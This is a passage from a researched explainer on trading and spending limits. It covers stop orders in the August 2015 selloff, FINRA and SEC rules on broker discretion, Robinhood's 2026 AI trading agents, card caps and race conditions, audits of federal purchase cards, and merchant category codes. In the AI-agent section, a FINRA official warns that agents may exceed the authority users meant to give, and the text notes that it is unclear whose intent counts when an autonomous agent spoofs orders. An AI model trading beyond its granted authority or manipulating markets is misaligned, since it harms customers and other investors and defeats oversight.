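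It is less clear how many of the market orders had started as stops. Markets Media's *Industry Seeks to Short Stop Orders* notes that the SEC staff's research did not detail where the extra orders came from. An exchange can't easily tell, because a triggered stop arrives from the broker looking like any other market order. NYSE Arca didn't accept stop orders, but Wilson and colleagues thought many of its market orders had probably begun as stops at brokers. The NYSE, which did accept them, saw a significant increase in stops that converted into market orders. The evidence suggests that stops deepened the fall, but it doesn't show by how much.

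Some investors who relied on stops did badly. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes an adviser who had set stops to limit losses to 15% but lost 30%. Dick told the committee that investors who held their shares through those first minutes were not severely affected, because prices rebounded.

### The NYSE withdraws stop orders

In November 2015, the NYSE announced it would stop accepting stop orders and good-till-canceled orders. NYSE's *Elimination of Stop and GTC order types* (2016), a reminder to trading firms, said the exchange would cancel any remaining orders of these types after the close on February 26, 2016, and reject new ones from February 29.

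Stacey Cunningham, then the NYSE's chief operating officer, told the SEC committee that stop orders offer some protection in normal markets but do the opposite in volatile ones. She said small investors probably didn't understand this, and brokers were better placed to explain it and encourage them to set a limit price. NYSE MKT, which made the same change, said in its filing that triggered stop orders could worsen volatility and sell at prices far from the quoted one, and that removing the order type would simplify the exchange's rules.

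The NYSE said in its reminder that brokers, which already held most stop orders, could still accept them from clients after the change. The withdrawal made the customer's broker responsible for watching the trigger and explaining the risk. It could not prevent another wave of selling unless brokers or their customers also changed what they did.

Brokers argued for keeping stops. Brown said many Schwab clients couldn't follow the market all day and had profitable positions to protect. He conceded that people often forget their stops and are surprised when a sudden move triggers one. His remedy was to remind clients to review their stop prices. Frank Childress of Wells Fargo Advisors said stops usually worked well for small investors and that eliminating them would reduce choice.

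The SEC staff mentioned one possible compromise, which is to require a limit price on every stop order. Dick objected that the order might then go unfilled in a falling market, as in the $38 example.

The committee also discussed how stop orders affect others. Joe Ratterman, a committee member, compared placing a stop order to changing lanes on a highway, which is dangerous but which carmakers have made safer with warning lights. Kevin Cronin, another member, replied that a multi-car crash also hurts the drivers behind, who had nothing to do with the lane change. He didn't want to ban stop orders, but thought some circumstances might call for treating them differently. A warning to the investor deals only with the investor's own risk, so an investor who understands and accepts that risk may still add to a cascade that hurts others.

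When someone entered a stop without a limit, Wells Fargo's system displayed a message suggesting one. Childress said that customers' use of limits on stops rose by about 35% after the firm added further measures in response to the August volatility, but most stops still had none. FINRA's 2016 notice urged brokers to explain the risks prominently wherever customers could enter stops online, and to consider building safeguards into their systems. Many American brokers still offer stop orders, though the SEC's 2026 bulletin advises investors to ask which kinds their firm accepts.

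## Discretionary and non-discretionary trading authority

Limit and stop orders let a customer decide most of the terms of a trade in advance. Customers can also leave decisions to the broker, such as when to buy a stock they have chosen, or even which investments to hold. American law regulates brokers according to which of these decisions they make. A broker who chooses only the time and price of a trade needs little formal permission. One who also chooses the security needs written authorization, and one who manages the whole account without consulting the customer generally falls under a separate law for investment advisers.

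Regulators wrote these rules for human brokers. Since May 2026, at least one large American broker has let customers use AI agents to trade for them, and it is unclear where those agents belong on the scale.

### Written permission and later review

FINRA Rule 3260 requires written authorization from the customer that names the individual or individuals who will exercise discretion. A designated partner, officer or manager of the firm must also accept the account in writing before those individuals make their first discretionary trade. The customer therefore knows who will make the decisions, and an employee can't take on that role without the firm's knowledge.

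The designated manager must then approve each discretionary order promptly in writing and review the account frequently. The rule doesn't require approval before the trade. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-22* (2015) proposed a revision, never adopted, that would have let managers approve trades afterwards and in bulk. Approval after the trade may reveal a pattern of bad trades, but it comes too late to serve as an enforcement point.

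The reviews are meant to catch excessive trading, which the rule bans. Trades are excessive if they are too large or too frequent for the account's financial resources and character. Suppose a broker with full written authority trades once a week in a $20,000 account and charges $50 each time. The commissions come to $2,600 a year, so the investments must gain 13% for the customer to break even. In a $2 million account, the same commissions would cost 0.13%. Each trade is within the broker's authority, and checking orders one at a time would reveal nothing wrong. A reviewer has to add up the year's trades and compare them with the customer's means.

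A broker who earns a commission on each trade has a reason to trade too much. The 2015 proposal would have exempted accounts charged only a flat fee or a percentage of their assets, because FINRA did not think excessive trading was a concern in those accounts.

The rule's wording has hardly changed in years. It differs from FINRA's *2510. Discretionary Accounts*, which it replaced, only in two cross-references to other rules.

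### Permission that lasts a day

None of these requirements applies if the customer chooses the security and the amount and leaves only the time or price to the broker. For example, a customer can phone and say, "Buy 100 shares of X today, whenever you think the price is good." The broker must note on the order ticket that it used this discretion, which helps a reviewer distinguish a decision to wait from a careless delay.

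The permission normally lapses at the end of the business day on which the customer gave it. To extend it, the customer must sign and date a specific written instruction. Under the 2015 proposal's more exact definition, permission given during normal trading hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., would have expired at the close, and permission given after the close would have lasted through the next session. FINRA understood that brokers already worked this way, and thought individual customers needed the rule's full protections for longer-lasting orders. If the permission didn't expire, a customer might forget it, as investors forget old limit orders, and the broker could still act on it months later.

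The rule also has an exception that lets a broker treat a customer's silence as consent, but only to an exchange that the broker has described in a letter beforehand. When two money market funds merge, for instance, a broker may write to customers that it will exchange their holdings unless they object. (These funds hold short-term debt, and investors use them much like cash.) The letter must compare the funds' fees and objectives, and the broker must wait at least 30 days after mailing it before making the exchange.

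### Not-held orders

A large investor may need a broker to fill an order over more than one day. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 200,000 shares of a stock trading at $30. Buying them all at once would push the price up. The fund can give the broker a not-held order, which lets the broker choose the time and price without having to match the prices available when the order arrived. The broker might buy about 20,000 shares a day for ten days, buying more on days with many sellers.

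This freedom can cost the fund money. If the price rises to $30.40 while the broker waits, the next 20,000 shares cost $8,000 more than they would have at $30. The fund can't object merely because a better price was available earlier, since it asked the broker to judge when to buy.

For institutional accounts, FINRA lets brokers keep the discretion given by a good-till-canceled, not-held order past the end of the day without a separate signed extension. In 2015, it declined to propose the same exception for individual customers.

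### The duty that covers what the customer left open

A broker still owes best execution to a customer who gives a not-held order. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026), a request for comment on that duty, traces it partly to the common-law duty of loyalty that an agent owes a principal. FINRA's best execution rule dates from 1968. The current version, Rule 5310, requires brokers to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market, so that the customer gets as favorable a price as prevailing conditions allow.

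To decide whether a broker's diligence was reasonable, FINRA considers the character of the market, the size and type of the transaction, how many markets the broker checked, how accessible the quotation was, and the terms of the customer's order. The duty grows as the customer's instruction becomes less specific. When the customer has fixed the price and time, the broker's diligence mostly concerns where to send the order, but it also covers price and time if the customer has left them open.

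A firm that doesn't examine its results order by order must review them at least once a quarter for each security and type of order, and the review must include markets the firm doesn't use. A firm that sends all its orders to another broker must still check the results.

The SEC may soon repeal the trade-through rule, which has worked alongside this duty since 2005. The rule generally requires trading venues to have policies that prevent trades at a price worse than the best one displayed elsewhere. For example, a venue shouldn't fill a customer's purchase at $50.02 while an exchange is displaying an offer to sell at $50. A computer can check this by comparing two prices. In proposing the repeal, the SEC argued that markets are now highly automated and competitive and that brokers would still owe best execution. Repeal would remove a simple minimum test and leave customers more dependent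 on reasonable diligence, which is much harder for a computer to check.

FINRA asks when a broker might properly send an order to a venue with a worse price than the best displayed price, and whether the best national quotation should remain a benchmark. It also asks whether to create safe harbors, practices that automatically count as compliance. One possible safe harbor would cover orders that a customer directs to a specific venue. FINRA's preliminary view is that the text of Rule 5310 still works but the guidance may need updating. The comment period closed on September 25, 2026.

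### Where a broker becomes an adviser

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people whose business is to advise others about securities for pay. Brokers already gave their customers plenty of advice, so Congress excluded brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and who receive no special compensation for it. The SEC explained how this exclusion applies to discretionary trading authority in a 2019 Federal Register interpretation.

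A broker can give frequent, important advice and still be excluded from regulation as an investment adviser, provided the advice is reasonably related to a primary business of carrying out trades. Discretion is different because the customer no longer decides whether to follow the advice. The SEC defines unlimited discretion as the ability or authority to buy and sell for a customer without consulting them. It considers this role so "comprehensive and continuous" that the advice is no longer incidental to trading. The customer is mainly paying someone to make investment decisions, which is an adviser's job.

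The SEC accepts that a broker may have temporary or limited discretion without becoming an adviser. It gives seven examples:

1. Choosing the time or price of an order for a definite amount of a specified security.
2. Making isolated or infrequent trades in a security, or a type of security, while the customer is unavailable for a limited period.
3. Managing cash, for instance by exchanging one money market fund for another.
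4. Trading to meet margin requirements (the collateral a customer must keep against a loan from the broker) or other obligations the customer has specified.
5. Selling securities and buying similar ones so that the customer can realize a loss for tax purposes.
6. Buying a bond with a specified credit rating and maturity.
7. Trading a security, or a type of security, within specific parameters the customer has set.

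The SEC looks at all the circumstances, so these examples are not automatic exemptions. An earlier version of the second example covered absences of up to a few months. The SEC dropped that phrase because a broker who makes decisions for months may have become an adviser.

A similar distinction applies to monitoring. A broker may agree to review an account every quarter and recommend changes, but the SEC says firms' policies should not allow brokers to provide continuous monitoring.

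Several commenters wanted the Advisers Act to cover any investment discretion. One argued that mismanagement and abuse become more likely when an intermediary controls someone else's money. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body, agreed that discretion should generally bring a broker under the Act but wanted exceptions for some temporary or limited cases. The SEC's position is close to the association's. The SEC also noted that giving brokers less discretion may lead to worse prices, because having to contact the customer before trading causes delay.

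### Five instructions, from a limit order to a whole portfolio

The FINRA and SEC rules can be applied to the same set of instructions.

| Instruction | What the broker chooses | FINRA's Rule 3260 | The SEC's 2019 interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy 100 shares of X at $50 or less." | The venue | No discretion under the rule | Brokerage |
| "Buy 100 shares of X today, at the time and price you think best." | Venue, time and price | Exempt until the end of the day | Brokerage (example 1) |
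| "Buy $10,000 of A-rated bonds that mature in five years." | Which bonds, as well as the above | Written authorization | Normally brokerage (example 6) |
| "I'm away for two weeks. Sell my airline stocks if you think it's wise." | Whether to trade at all, which stocks to sell and how many shares | Written authorization | Normally brokerage (example 2) |
| "Manage my savings." | Every investment decision | Written authorization | Advisory |

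FINRA requires a broker to have written authorization to fill an order for bonds when the customer hasn't specified which ones. The SEC allows a broker more discretion than this before it treats the relationship as advisory, so a broker can need written authorization for a trade without being an adviser.

A computer can check less as the instructions become more open-ended. It can check every term of the limit order. For the bond order, it can check the rating and maturity but not whether another bond would have suited the customer better. For "manage my savings", it can check little more than whether the account has enough money. The customer then has to rely on the adviser's legal duties and people who review the decisions afterwards.

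### AI agents in brokerage accounts

In May 2026 the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents from other companies to its trading platform. According to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026), an agent trades from a dedicated account and can use only the money the customer has moved there. At launch, agents could trade only stocks. Customers get a notification of each trade but don't have to approve it first, and they can disconnect the agent with a single tap. In a dispute, Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instructions with what the agent did.

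The separate account restricts what the agent can trade with, but lawyers at the firm Husch Blackwell note on LexBlog that a connected agent can still read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

The May version was for technical users who could supply their own agent. In late September, Robinhood introduced built-in agents for its roughly 29 million customers, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). A customer picks an OpenAI or Anthropic model and gives it instructions in plain English. The customer can limit how much the agent trades at a time and require it to ask for approval before each transaction.

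By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts through the technical version. Robinhood said agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day, or roughly 200 times per account. That number may include requests for data, so it doesn't show how often agents trade. Customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts by the company's October 27 earnings call, according to a Chinese translation, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, though Robinhood said use was accelerating.

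Customers can give these agents instructions that leave them almost any degree of discretion. "Buy $200 of Ford stock", one of Roberts's examples, names the security and the amount, so the agent has little left to decide. Customers can also set up a "Loop", a standing task in which the agent might check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. If the customer defines the conditions precisely, a Loop resembles a stop order or the SEC's seventh example.

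Robinhood also describes a Loop that looks for opportunities overnight. If the customer gives no further instructions, the agent chooses the security, the amount and the time without consulting anyone. A human broker with the same standing instruction would probably have unlimited discretion in the SEC's sense.

The separately funded account limits the money at risk, as a spending cap does, but the agent can still choose any permitted trade within it. A customer who deposits $500 and asks the agent to invest it has limited the possible loss without making any of the investment decisions. None of the SEC's seven examples relies on a cap alone.

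### Whose decisions are they?

LexBlog reports that Robinhood's terms treat an agent's investment decisions as the customer's own and that the customer assumes all the risk. According to InvestmentNews, the company says it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the outside agents that customers connect. Robinhood also says that hosting agents isn't financial advice, and compares an agent's suggestions and actions to what a customer would get by asking the internet or a friend.

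There is a good case for treating an AI agent as the customer's own tool. Investors have long used automated instructions, such as trailing stops, and some write programs that pick stocks by formula. The broker that receives those orders doesn't have discretion, because the customer chose the method and can stop it. A customer who uses an AI agent likewise chooses the model, writes the instructions, funds the account and can disconnect the agent. Software also can't consent to act for someone, as the legal definition of agency requires. If no other person has agreed to make the decisions, it seems reasonable to attribute them to the customer. Treating brokers as advisers whenever a customer connects an agent might also lead them to block independent agents, leaving customers with less choice.

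The opposing view is that someone is acting as an investment adviser without accepting an adviser's duties. A customer can work out in advance what a trailing stop will do at any price, but can't predict what an agent will buy overnight, so they are relying on the agent's judgment much as they would on an adviser's. A contract that attributes every trade to the customer may settle who bears the loss, but it doesn't change who or what selected the investment.

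This argument became stronger in September, when Robinhood started hosting agents itself. The company now offers the menu of models and the Loops feature, and it plans to charge for most agent use by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes. Under the SEC's interpretation, a clearly definable charge for investment advice is special compensation, which disqualifies a broker from the exclusion even if the advice is incidental. Robinhood could reply that the customer is paying for computing, not advice.

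The comparison with a friend is also weaker than it sounds, because a friend who suggests a stock leaves the decision to the customer, while an agent can place the order. In 2015 a New York Stock Exchange rule required brokers to get the customer's written authorization, and the authorized person's signature, before accepting orders from anyone else. FINRA proposed a similar rule for all its member firms, and understood that most already required some form of authorization. The proposal would not have applied when a customer shared online access and the broker had no reason to know that someone else was placing an order. Robinhood does know that an agent is placing orders, because it provides a special account and connection for the agent.

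Whether a trading agent should be treated as an adviser depends on the instruction and on who supplies the agent. A customer who asks for $200 of Ford stock has made the important decision, and the agent does little more than place the order. The case for treating the agent as an adviser is stronger when Robinhood's built-in agent runs an open-ended strategy. Outside agents are harder to classify, because Robinhood doesn't choose them and the developer may not know that a customer is using its model to trade.

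Rule 3260 would be awkward to apply to either version. It requires the customer to authorize a named individual, and an AI model isn't one. If regulators decided that the broker held the discretion, a manager would also have to approve each of the agent's orders promptly in writing. Robinhood would probably have to redesign the product, or FINRA would have to change the rule.

The answer also matters for market abuse. In futures and other commodity markets, American law prohibits spoofing, which is placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before it trades. LexBlog points out that it is unclear whose intent counts when an autonomous agent enters and cancels the orders. The federal commodities regulator has consistently held firms responsible for algorithmic trading, but LexBlog doubts that those cases settle how the law applies to AI agents.

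In June 2026, seven members of Congress asked the SEC to clarify by July 31 whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes the broker's obligations, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether agents trained on similar data might trade alike and worsen market stress, as groups of stop orders can.

As of early December 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA appears to have said publicly whether the customer, the broker or the developer holds the discretion. LexBlog suggests the SEC may answer the question case by case, through enforcement actions that could lead to years of litigation.

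FINRA has discussed the risks of AI agents without resolving this question. In the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, lists agents that execute trades among the types firms are exploring and warns that agents may exceed the authority a user intended to give. InvestmentNews covered the post in January in *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). The post states that it creates no new requirements or interpretations.

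FINRA's annual oversight report, published on December 7, gives firms more specific advice about using AI agents. Its suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems that trade, make payments or modify accounts (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*).

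## Card spending caps and virtual cards

Robinhood customers limit what a trading agent can lose by choosing how much money to put in its account. A company can similarly limit spending on an employee's payment card by setting caps for the card issuer to check. These caps can apply to the amount of each payment, the total over a period, or the number of payments.

### How the issuer decides

The issuer compares the card's rules with the authorization request, which gives the amount and identifies the merchant. Zmuda's *Seeing like a network*, an article for the payments company Increase, gives the example of a $145.50 request from a Safeway store.

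Issuers can also check the merchant's country and the entry mode, which is how the merchant obtained the card details. Stripe lets a company allow or block payments based on whether the card is physically present. Airwallex, another payments company, lets a customer block online payments, contactless payments or cash withdrawals, and set different rules for home and abroad.

Let a be the amount of the proposed payment, S the total spent so far in the period, and n the number of payments already approved. Let A be the cap on each payment, M the cap for the period, and N the cap on the number of payments. The issuer approves the payment only if:

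- a ≤ A
- S + a ≤ M
- n + 1 ≤ N
- the card's rules allow the merchant, its category, its country and the entry mode

The issuer declines the payment if any condition fails. S and n are running totals, like the number of shares already bought under a limit order.

A spending cap can apply to a single category of merchant. In an example from Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a company limits an employee to $40 a week at fast-food restaurants. The employee can still spend freely at other merchants unless the company also lists the categories it allows or blocks. Where caps overlap, the strictest applies. If the company sets no cap, Stripe limits a new card to $500 a day.

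A cap can apply to a single card or to the cardholder. An employee with five cards, each capped at $500 a month, can spend $2,500 in total, while a $500 monthly cap on the cardholder covers all five cards together. Stripe also counts spending on a replaced card toward the new card's caps, so an employee can't get a fresh allowance by reporting a card lost.

### Six events on one card

Suppose an employee's card has a $500 cap on each payment and a $2,000 monthly cap. The employee has spent $800 this month. The card's rules allow all the merchants, and this issuer subtracts refunds from the running total.

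| Event | Issuer's check | Result | Month's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. $480 for a chair | $800 + $480 = $1,280 | Approve | $1,280 |
| 2. $620 for a printer | $620 is more than $500 | Decline | $1,280 |
| 3. $420 for a monitor | $1,280 + $420 = $1,700 | Approve | $1,700 |
| 4. $200 refund for a lamp | None needed | Subtract | $1,500 |
| 5. $400 for a train ticket | $1,500 + $400 = $1,900 | Approve | $1,900 |
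| 6. $350 for a software subscription that renews at the same moment | $1,500 + $350 = $1,850 | Approve | $2,250 |

The refund leaves enough under the cap for either of the last two payments, but not both. Because the requests arrive together, the issuer checks each against the old total of $1,500. It approves both, and the employee ends the month $250 over the cap.

Programmers call this a race condition. An issuer can prevent it by finishing one request, including the update to the total, before it starts the next. It would then approve the train ticket, raise the total to $1,900 and decline the subscription.

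Stripe doesn't promise to do this. According to its guide, a payment can take up to 30 seconds to appear in the running total, so the two requests don't have to be simultaneous. Software can make several purchases in that time, which an employee in a shop will rarely do. If ten requests for $500 reached the card within those 30 seconds, each might fit under the monthly cap on its own, and the issuer could approve $5,000.

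The cap on each payment doesn't have this weakness because it needs no running total. A company that needs a strict monthly limit can keep its own total on the server that answers Stripe's authorization requests.

### Virtual cards

A virtual card is a card number with no physical card. A company can create one for a single task and give it much tighter rules than an employee's everyday card could have.

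A single-use card has a count cap N of 1. Stripe invalidates the card after use, so anyone who later steals the number from the shop's records can't spend with it. But the cap also blocks part of a purchase that involves more than one charge. If a shop sends an order in two parcels and requests a separate payment for each, the issuer will decline the second. Some card systems allow other values of N. For example, an older Stripe software library, documented in HexDocs' *Stripe.Issuing.Types*, has a field for the maximum number of approvals.

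A merchant-locked card works at only one merchant, so it suits a monthly subscription. Stripe is still testing a control that uses the merchant's identification number. For now, a company can have its own server compare the merchant's name with the expected one. The lock doesn't stop the merchant from raising its price, so the company still needs a spending cap.

The issuer of an expiring card declines every request made outside set dates, much like the time in force of a stock order. Airwallex's *Authorization controls* includes a start and an end date, so a company could give a contractor a card that works only during a two-week job. The end date applies to authorization, so a payment the issuer approves on the last day can still clear afterwards.

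Some delivery platforms wait until the moment of purchase to decide whether to allow a charge. Zmuda describes couriers who buy customers' groceries with cards that have a zero balance. When a courier pays, the platform's server has about four seconds to approve or decline the charge, and it can compare the amount with the customer's order.

### When the final amount is higher

The issuer checks caps only at authorization, so a tip added later can push a payment over the cap. For example, a $480 restaurant bill passes a $500 cap, but a 20% tip brings the cleared amount to $576. To keep meals under $500 with tips of up to 20%, the company would have to set the cap at about $416.

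A fuel pump has to check the card before the driver fills the tank. It may request $1, to confirm that the card works, or an estimate such as $150. The cap barely restricts the purchase if the pump requests $1, but a $150 request may temporarily use up $150 of the monthly cap even when the driver buys $40 of fuel.

Hotels request authorization for an estimated amount at check-in and may add meals or damage charges after the guest has left. Offline payments are even harder to control. A card terminal on a plane, for example, may accept a payment without contacting the issuer, which then learns of the sale only at clearing. The sale goes through without any check against the card's caps, expiry date or merchant list.

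Stripe's transaction records distinguish "over-captures", where the merchant collects more than the issuer authorized, from "force captures", where it collects without a matching authorization. This helps a company find charges to dispute.

### How US agencies set their limits

The US government's purchase cards provide unusually detailed public evidence about caps, because auditors publish what they find. Federal employees use these cards for routine supplies and services. Spending on them grew from $527 million in fiscal 1993 to $19.5 billion in fiscal 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*. The General Services Administration (GSA) counted 82 million transactions worth $39.4 billion in fiscal 2025 across SmartPay, the wider program it runs, which also covers travel cards.

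Each agency sets a limit on single purchases and another on the total for a billing cycle, usually a month. Agencies must keep a record of both limits for every card.

The main reference point for single purchases is the micro-purchase threshold, below which federal employees can use simplified buying procedures, generally without seeking competing quotes. The government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* lists it as $2,500 in 1994, $3,500 in 2015, $10,000 in 2020 and $15,000 since October 1, 2025. Some construction and service purchases have much lower thresholds, while emergency purchases inside the United States can go up to $25,000.

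Agencies don't have to set card limits that high. GSA's *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* (2025) advises them to consider what they need to buy and their current limits. An older version of the GSA bulletin says that a review of cardholders' spending may justify lower limits. At the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), most cardholders still had a $3,500 limit in fiscal 2024, when the general threshold was $10,000.

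### What auditors found

A 2008 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated from a statistical sample that nearly 41% of purchase card transactions from July 2005 to June 2006 failed basic controls. In these cases, the agency could not show both that the purchase was properly authorized and that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. In a second sample, of purchases over $2,500, the failure rate was 48%.

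A later review, GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), was more reassuring. From a random sample of 300, it estimated that 22% of the more than 17 million micro-purchases in fiscal 2014 had incomplete records of the approval process, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points or less. It also searched the data for suspicious purchases and found little evidence of fraud. The two reviews tested different things, so the fall from 41% to 22% doesn't measure how much the controls improved.

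A cap can't prevent most of these failures. A bank can check that a purchase costs less than $3,500, but it can't check whether a supervisor approved the request or whether the goods arrived. The Department of the Interior had given its cardholders blanket permission for most micro-purchases, without any record of a request or approval. When GAO recommended such records, the department replied that they would cost more than they saved.

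GSA has had trouble with its own cards too. *GSA Releases Audit Report of its Purchase Card Program*, by the law firm Jackson Kelly, reports that 23 of 35 randomly selected transactions lacked required documents, and 17 were still unsupported after the auditors followed up.

*Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (NARA OIG, 2025) tested 49 transactions at the National Archives and reported 20 breaches of card policy or guidance. Eleven involved inadequate proof that goods had arrived, and seven involved missing records of when an account closed. In the other two, someone other than the cardholder had apparently used the card. One of these people had saved the card details in a personal account on a shopping website, although the purchase appeared legitimate. The auditors chose transactions that looked risky, so these results can't be used to estimate the error rate for all 11,153 purchases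 that year.

### The $1 limit

In February 2025 the Trump administration used card caps to stop most routine card spending. GSA (2025) set a $1 limit on all its cardholders' accounts and asked 15 other agencies to reduce their limits and number of cards. It called the $1 limit a common way to reduce risk.

On February 26, President Trump signed an executive order, *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025), that told agencies to treat employees' cards as frozen for 30 days. The order made exceptions for disaster relief and other critical services, and let agencies add more. Agencies carried it out by setting limits of $1, a figure the order didn't mention. The Social Security Administration, for example, set the single-transaction limit on its purchase and travel cards to $1, according to its inspector general (SSA OIG, 2026). *Paperwork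 Over Plastic* (Thomas, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that most agencies had set the same limit on single purchases.

A $1 cap blocks nearly every purchase but leaves the account open, so an agency can restore the card by changing one number. Some agencies went further and deactivated cards. By early March, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting initiative, had announced that about 24,000 cards were no longer active, according to Fortune (2025).

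The limits soon interfered with ordinary work. *DOGE's $1 spending card limit touches everything* (Natanson, Davies and Lamothe, 2025), which drew on records and interviews with more than two dozen affected employees, reported disruption to dumpster pickups at national parks and to supplies of liquid nitrogen for military medical research. The Army also couldn't pay genealogists who trace the relatives of missing soldiers so that the military can identify remains from DNA. An Army spokesperson told Fortune that the work was continuing and that the Army had begun seeking an exception so it could resume payments.

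These accounts show that the cap blocked useful purchases, but not how many it blocked or how much wasteful spending it prevented. At the Social Security Administration, the inspector general had already rated the risk of improper card purchases as low in fiscal 2024. The issuer could enforce the $1 limit there just as easily as at a badly run agency, because applying the limit doesn't require knowing how good an agency's controls are or why a purchase is being made. Officials had to identify the critical services themselves and raise the limits on the cards used for them.

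The 30-day freeze ended on March 28, 2025, and the administration didn't extend it. But GSA's *Guidance on the Charge Card Freeze* (2025) told agencies to keep reducing their number of cards. From August, it also asked them to report each month how many cards had limits above $1. GSA withdrew the guidance in January 2026.

### Split purchases

A cardholder can try to get around the cap by dividing a purchase into smaller ones. Federal rules prohibit this practice, called splitting, but each smaller purchase can still pass the issuer's checks.

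The National Archives audit found a likely example of a split purchase, which the auditors classified as "potential." A cardholder with a $5,000 single-purchase limit paid one merchant $3,209.77 and, a minute later, $2,584.94, for a total of $5,794.71. The payments covered one truck shipment from two locations in Los Angeles to a presidential library. Although there were two pickup points, both charges were on the same invoice and the same internal purchase request.

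An issuer could catch this pattern by comparing the day's total payments to each merchant with the single-purchase cap. That rule would have stopped the second payment. It would also block two unrelated purchases from the same online shop if their total exceeded the cap, and it would miss a purchase divided between two merchants or two days. The invoice and purchase request would often show whether the payments were for one purchase, but the issuer doesn't receive them with the authorization request.

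Agencies therefore rely largely on reviewing transactions afterward. GSA's *Appendix E Purchase Card* lets reviewers ask for more documents when transactions look like parts of one purchase. At the National Archives, a 2019 audit recommended giving supervisors better instructions for spotting split purchases, but the agency still hadn't done so by August 2025.

### Bunching below a threshold

Economists look for evasion of limits by counting purchases at each price. If a limit at $100,000 had no effect, there should be roughly as many purchases just below it as just above, aside from the effect of people's preference for round numbers. Economists call an unusual concentration just below the limit "bunching".

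Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied federal contracts awarded between 2006 and 2016, which were larger than typical card purchases. Contracts up to a threshold qualified for simpler procedures, and in fiscal 2011 the government raised that threshold from $100,000 to $150,000. Carril found a pronounced spike in the number of contracts just below $100,000 before the change and a similar one just below $150,000 afterwards. The spike moved with the threshold, so a preference for round numbers can't explain it.

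Splitting contracts, such as turning one for $120,000 into one for $100,000 and another for $20,000, does not seem to explain most of the bunching. If it did, the bunching would come mainly from offices that bought from the same supplier more than once in a year. But Carril found an almost identical pattern among offices and suppliers with only one contract between them. The pattern also barely changed among offices that had bought a particular product only once.

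In Carril's third test, the number of contracts rose after the threshold was raised. If offices had been splitting contracts, the number should have fallen, because they could have recombined the pieces. Carril estimated that the change led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year, worth $546 million in spending. Buyers had apparently been making purchases smaller, or giving them up, to avoid the more demanding procedures.

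*Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of public purchasing in Colombia, also found that splitting explained little of the bunching. Small purchases just below a threshold were no more likely than those far below it to have a related purchase by the same public body within 45 days. They were 0.6 percentage points more likely to have one from the same supplier, from a base of 2%, so some splitting probably occurred.

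More commonly, officials got past the Colombian threshold by increasing the contract later, which the law allows by up to 50% of the original value. Like a tip added to a restaurant card payment, the increase came after the original amount had been checked against the limit. Officials added money to 48.9% of the contracts that started just below the threshold, compared with 44.1% of those that started just above it.

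Neither study measured card purchases, and a card cap works differently from a contract threshold. A buyer can exceed the contract threshold by doing more paperwork, whereas the issuer declines a card payment above the cap. That could make cardholders more tempted to split purchases. They may also respond as the buyers in Carril's study did, for example by choosing a $495 printer when a $520 one would have been better value.

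### The most a card can lose

Caps let a company estimate its greatest possible loss before it hands out a card, but that loss can exceed the monthly cap if a thief's spending falls in two monthly periods. Stripe's monthly periods start at midnight Coordinated Universal Time, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter. If a thief there stole the card with a $500 cap on each payment and a $2,000 monthly cap on the last afternoon of the month, they could make four $500 purchases before 7 p.m. and four more after it, for a total of $4,000. Delayed running totals, tips and offline payments could add to that.

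The company can make this estimate without predicting what the thief will buy, but the caps don't help it estimate how much of an honest employee's spending will be useful. An employee who spends $1,900 a month on things the company doesn't need can pass every check and waste $22,800 a year. Cutting the monthly cap to $1,000 would reduce the waste but also block nearly half the spending of a colleague who needs $1,900 a month to do their job.

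## Merchant category codes: naming where money may go

A spending cap limits how much an employee can spend, but not what they buy. Many companies therefore also restrict the card by merchant category code (MCC), such as 5942 for book stores or 5812 for restaurants.

The acquirer (the merchant's bank) assigns the code, and each authorization request carries it to the issuer in a standard message format, ISO 8583. In Zmuda's Safeway example, the code is 5411, for grocery stores.

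The issuer then checks the code against a list. An allow-list limits the card to the listed codes, while a block-list excludes them. A company might give a driver a card that allows only 5542, the code for fuel pumps, or give a manager a card that blocks only 7995, the code for betting.

If the networks create a new code, an allow-list will decline it until someone adds it to the list, while a block-list will approve it until someone does the same.

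### How a merchant gets its code

Visa (2025) instructs acquirers to choose the code that describes the merchant's primary business, measured by annual sales. In one example from its merchant data manual, a shop sells books, stationery, newspapers and music CDs. Books make up most of its sales, so the correct code is 5942, and the issuer sees a book store even when the customer buys only envelopes.

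A merchant with several lines of business can use a separate code for each, and sometimes must. A flower shop inside a hotel needs the florists' code even if the hotel owns the shop. A restaurant with a nightclub downstairs needs two codes if each has its own name and its own place to pay. A beauty salon whose day spa now brings in more money than its haircuts can switch to the code for spas, or keep the salon code and process spa payments on a second device.

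Some codes describe how a merchant sells instead of what it sells. A company that sells through catalogs or telemarketing must use a direct marketing code, whatever its products. A card that allows only office-supply stores could therefore decline a catalog order for paper that those stores also sell.

### From industrial classification to ISO 18245

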